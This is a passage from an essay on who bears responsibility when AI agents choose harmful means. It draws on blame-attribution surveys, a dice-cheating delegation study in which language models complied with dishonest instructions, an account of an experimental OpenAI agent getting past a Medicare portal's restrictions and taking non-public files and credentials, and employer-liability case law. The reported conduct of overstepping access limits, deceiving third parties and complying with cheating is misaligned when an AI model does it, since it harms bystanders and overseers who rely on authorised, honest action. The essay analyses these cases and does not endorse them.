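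It would be simpler to tell her how the planner influenced her and ask whether she still stands by her request. This is worth doing because she may well change it. If she keeps it, though, that is only weak evidence that the request is free of the planner's influence. Participants in the second set of writing experiments moved towards the assistant's side even after being warned about its bias, and people who have formed a new opinion usually have reasons for it.

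A record made before the influence began is better evidence. The traveller could write down what she wants before she opens the first draft, then check what she has added, dropped or relaxed by the end. She would still have to decide which changes she had good reason to make. This resembles working with the coach in Zhu and colleagues' game, where players wrote their own draft before they got the model's input. Only 15% of players preferred to work that way.

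The criterion is hardest to apply to people who had no prior preference, such as the traveller who asked only for a good holiday. If the agent's draft leaves her wanting a hike, it hasn't helped her discover an existing wish, but "steering" seems too strong a word if the agent picked the hike at random.

If nearly all of one agent's undecided customers come to want beaches and nearly all of another's come to want mountains, the agents' leanings are determining what those customers ask for. No single conversation would reveal this, because it would show only a customer who asked for a beach and got one.

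## Who is held responsible when the AI chooses harmful means

A traveller who ends up on a beach because of her AI agent's leanings has little to complain about, and nobody else is hurt. But if the agent gets her a reduced fare by inventing a dead relative, the airline loses money to a lie she never asked for, and it will want someone to pay. Who should pay is a separate question from whose goal the lie served.

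### Blame for choosing the theft

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had people in Britain and the United States read a story in which a man called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI works out for itself that the best way is to hack into hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions. Participants rated how far Brown and the AI had each caused the loss, how much each was to blame and how well each could have foreseen it. Each rating had its own scale from 0 to 100, so the scores for Brown and the AI didn't have to add up to 100.

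In a first study of 50 people, the AI scored 80.4 as a cause and Brown scored 42.2. A second study, with about 160 people, varied how much Brown had decided. In one version he told the AI to get the money by breaking into accounts. In another he asked only for money, as before. In the third he mentioned his political ambitions but asked for nothing, and the AI decided to gather money to increase its own influence.

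| What Brown decided | AI as cause | Brown as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal and the means | 62.2 | 82 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The goal only | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| Neither | 78.1 | 48 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

In the middle row, a human states an objective and a planner picks the means. Participants blamed the planner more than the human, which appears to support the view that the team pursues the goals of whoever makes the plan.

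The bottom row makes that reading doubtful. If people were blaming whoever had the goal, they should have blamed Brown much less when the AI wanted influence for itself than when it was getting money he had requested. His scores barely changed, and Carro and Lagnado found no significant difference between the two versions in how much people thought each party had caused the loss. Participants seem to have focused on who chose the theft and given very little weight to its purpose, so their ratings are poor evidence about goals.

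In the top row, the story in which Brown orders the theft calls him "a malicious user", while the other two just call him a user. Some of the rise in his scores may come from the word "malicious" rather than from his naming the means.

### Changing who did what

In a third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a person carried it out. When the AI asked only for money and the person decided to hack the bank, participants gave the person a causal rating of about 92 and the AI a rating below 30. Whether human or AI, the one who chose and committed the theft got the higher rating.

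Participants still rated the human higher than an AI in the same position. A person who chose to hack the bank scored about 92, compared with 79.5 for an AI that did so. A person who asked for money scored 50.9, compared with less than 30 for an AI. When the instruction named the theft, so both knew the plan, participants rated the human as the greater cause whether he gave the order or followed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI under orders as having less choice than a person, who could have refused. If so, the ratings partly reflect what participants believed about machines before they read the story.

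Another study added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Brown asked only for money, the company had skipped the security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants rated the company and the AI about equally as causes of the loss. The AI's ratings hardly changed, but Brown's fell significantly, even though the story now mentioned that he had left the AI unsupervised. Some philosophers, including those Nyholm was answering, worry that autonomous machines leave nobody to blame. These participants readily blamed a human, though often not the user.

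The last study split the AI into a language model that interpreted Brown's request and turned it into steps, and a separate tool that carried them out. When Brown had asked only for money, the tool scored 78.4 as a cause, the language model 68.7 and Brown 25. The blame ratings were in the same order.

People who think the goal belongs to the planner might have expected the planning component to come first, since it decided on the theft and directed the tool. Carro and Lagnado explain the result by closeness to the harm. Earlier research also found that when one human instructs another, people tend to see the one who acts as the greater cause. The result need not count much against the planner view, because a getaway driver's boss may have come up with the whole idea for a robbery even if witnesses mostly remember the driver.

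Brown's rating as a cause is harder to explain. He made the same request, but his rating was half what it was when the story described the AI as a single system. Carro and Lagnado think participants spread responsibility over however many parts the story gave them. Most real agents have several parts, so a lawyer could make a user look more or less responsible by choosing how to describe the software.

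These are judgements about a single invented crime by people with no stake in it. In a real case, people usually dispute who decided what, but here participants read that the AI "took the initiative". Carro and Lagnado also warn that people may not act as they say they would in a survey. Nobody asked the participants whose goal the theft served.

### Leaving the means open on purpose

The story makes Brown innocent. He wanted money, and the narrator assures us that he didn't ask for a crime. A real person who makes a vague request may be hoping for a crime without asking for one.

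Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with dice. Participants watched ten rolls in private and earned one cent for every point they reported. An honest reporter could expect 10 × 3.5 = 35 cents, and someone who claimed ten sixes got 60 cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others instructed a machine to report for them, using one of three methods the researchers assigned.

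Some participants wrote rules stating which number the machine should report for each face of the die. To cheat, they had to enter something like "if the roll is 2, report 6". Others trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports: one honest, one sometimes too high, and one always six. The rest set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How the rolls were reported | Participants who stayed honest |
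|---|---|
| By the participant | 95% |
| By a machine following the participant's rules | about 75% |
| By a machine trained on chosen examples | about 50% |
| By a machine with a goal set on the dial | about 15% |

When people only had to set a goal, at least 84% chose a setting that led to some cheating. The 597 people in this study were randomly assigned a method, so the method caused the difference. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and they cheated at similar rates.

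Köbis and colleagues think that people find lying morally uncomfortable because they don't like to see themselves as liars. Someone who writes "report 6" has to admit to herself that she is lying, but she can get the same lie by turning a dial towards profit, without having to spell it out.

The machine chose the lies in that nobody dictated them. But it had no use for the money, and it would have reported the rolls accurately on the accuracy setting. By the swap test, then, the cheating followed from what the human wanted. Leaving the choice of means to the machine helped her pursue a goal she preferred not to state.

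A model's use of harmful means doesn't by itself show that it has a harmful goal. The means may serve something the user wanted but didn't say, or the model may be pursuing the stated objective while ignoring a requirement nobody wrote down.

The dice are an unusually clear case, though, because nobody can make honest reports of a die more profitable. A participant who chose profit over accuracy was therefore asking for lies, even if she didn't say so. There are thousands of honest ways to make money, so we can infer much less about Brown from his request. How much we can infer about a person from a vague objective depends on whether decent means could have met it. "Generate money quickly" falls in between, because few honest ways of making money are quick.

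People also cheated less when they gave instructions in ordinary language, which is how most people use an AI agent. Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions for a machine and for a human helper. Participants said that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, which is close to the figure for written rules and far below that for the dial. The researchers found no clear evidence that people asked for more cheating from a machine than from a human. Independent readers, however, saw a request to cheat in 40% of the instructions. Some participants may have hinted at cheating in words they could still describe as honest.

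In separate tests, the researchers passed the instructions to language models and to 975 human helpers. Both nearly always reported honestly when told to. When the instructions asked for full cheating, many humans refused and reported the true dice rolls, although they could earn more by complying. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 79%. The most effective warning the researchers tried was an explicit ban on misreporting the dice, placed at the end of the user's instructions.

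These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence of what current ones would do. But the comparison shows what someone loses by replacing a person with a compliant machine. A bookkeeper told to invent receipts may refuse, which protects the tax office as well as her employer's conscience. A planner that is only as honest as its user removes that protection, even though none of its goals conflict with the user's.

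### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent used unauthorised means on a task, though no one has shown that anybody wanted it to. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it didn't plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of its tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. According to a company statement reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model should have answered from published statistics.

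The agent had trouble finding the information. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Researchers use the portal for aggregate figures, and it is separate from the systems that hold personal claims. The agent got past the portal's restrictions and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records.

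This is a little like the blocking test, but with real obstacles instead of ones set by a tester. When the agent was refused in one place, it tried another, and when it was refused again, it found a way around the refusal. According to public accounts, it kept pursuing the figure it had been asked for. Its behaviour fits the goal "find the figure, with or without permission" better than the goal OpenAI says it intended, "find the figure in published sources". The requirement to use published sources was lost somewhere between OpenAI and the agent's plan.

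The agent also retrieved internal files and credentials, which it didn't obviously need to find the answer. It may have done so as part of the search or for some other reason, and the published accounts don't establish which. Investigators could learn more by giving the model the same task with the figure on an easily found public page. If it read the page and stopped, breaking into the portal was only a means of getting the figure. Unauthorised access would begin to look like part of its effective goal if it tried to break into the portal anyway.

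Australian ministers spoke of the agent almost as a culprit. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent but it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. A later press release from his office, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), called it "a rogue AI agent". Yet he directed his complaint at OpenAI. He told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that Australia was extremely concerned, and said publicly that the company had taken "way too long" to report the incident, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

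OpenAI had identified the breach by mid-August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox for security tip-offs. In that email, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Within the government, the news took nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office. Albanese said investigators would also look at why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

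OpenAI said it had not intended its agent's break-in but accepted blame for it, and the two positions are consistent. In September the company said, "Our models took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. He called the breach accidental but said the company's response was "not good enough", The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports.

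Responsibility was easier to assign here because OpenAI was both user and developer. It had set the task, built the model and run it without the usual safeguards, so there was nobody else to blame. In Brown's case, participants had to divide responsibility between a customer, a company and a machine. Australia would have had a much harder time deciding whom to hold responsible if a member of the public had typed the question about skin medicines into a commercial agent.

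On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the breach. It plans to create a regulator that can penalise AI companies, and to require those companies to report incidents quickly. The review also suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit this offence if it developed a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. On that description, a prosecutor would not have to prove that the company or the model intended the harm.

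The new rules are still only plans. At the start of December, the government intended to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law. Federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics.

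### Liability for means someone else chose

Courts held people liable for means they hadn't chosen long before there were AI agents. In common-law countries, an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer has forbidden them. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had given its drivers written instructions not to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver pulled across the path of a rival anyway, and the company had to pay for the damage because he had done it in the course of driving its bus.

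The rule has a limit that resembles the problem of the taxi driver's detour. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), the judge said a master is liable for a servant who goes out of his way while on the master's business, but not for one who is "on a frolic of his own". The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, puts an act outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any of the employer's purposes.

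The employee's purpose does matter here, but serving any purpose of the employer is enough. The bus driver may have wanted more passengers for the company, or he may have acted out of hatred for the rival driver. The company would probably have had to pay in either case, as long as he was also doing his job. A judgment against an employer therefore shows that the wrong was connected with the work, but not why the employee did it.

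The rule is awkward to extend to an AI agent, which is not an employee. The American test depends on what the employee intends, and the four views differ partly on whether a language model intends anything. Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional. A court could use these factors to apply the test, but it would be classifying the conduct for a legal purpose, as courts already do when they attribute intentions to companies without first settling whether a company has a mind. A court also usually has to judge a single act, which is weak evidence of an effective goal.

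A tribunal in British Columbia did not need to answer this question in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A man whose grandmother had died asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction afterwards, but the airline's policy, set out on another page of the same site, didn't allow this. When he asked for the money, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said.

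The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal didn't need to decide whether the chatbot had a goal, and nobody suggested that the airline had wanted to mislead a grieving customer. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information, not a harmful plan. But the tribunal's reasoning would do little to help a company that blamed its agent for a plan the company had let it make.

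### Users who could not have known

Air Canada and the bus company had each put someone or something to work for profit. The same rule is much less obviously fair to a person who types one sentence into an agent. An employer can choose its staff, train them, watch them, dismiss them and insure itself against their mistakes. The traveller can do hardly any of this. She doesn't know how the developer trained her agent, and she had no reason to think that "find me the cheapest flight" would lead to a story about a dead relative. If she must answer for whatever means the agent chooses, anyone who uses an agent is taking a risk they can't see or estimate.

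Excusing her would give every user the same excuse. If users were responsible only for the means they named, they would have an incentive to name none. The people who turned the dial towards profit could all truthfully have said that they never told the machine to lie. The stranger who is harmed also had less say than the user. He didn't choose the agent or benefit from its work, and the airline didn't ask anyone to deceive it.

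A user can be held responsible for the result without being treated as a criminal. The traveller might have to return the discount, since she has no claim to money that a lie obtained for her. She would still not be guilty of fraud if she had not been dishonest herself, which the offence generally requires. But in many countries, criminal law can treat someone who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it as having known it. This doctrine, wilful blindness, would cover a user who had good reason to think her agent was lying and made sure not to check.

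The rest of the cost could fall on the company that built the agent, because it can test how the agent behaves when an honest route is expensive or closed. Participants in the developer study moved in this direction without prompting, and Australia's proposed offence would too. A company that had taken reasonable steps would have a defence, which strict liability would not allow. Holding the company liable wouldn't help much if it were abroad, bankrupt or unknown, as it might be with a free model that someone has altered and passed on. The airline could then recover its loss only from the traveller.

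Her position also changes once she knows what the agent did. Suppose the airline writes to her about the dead relative, and she pays back the discount and apologises. A month later she asks the same agent for another cheap flight, with the same settings and no instruction to be honest. If it invents another dead relative, she can hardly say she couldn't have foreseen it.
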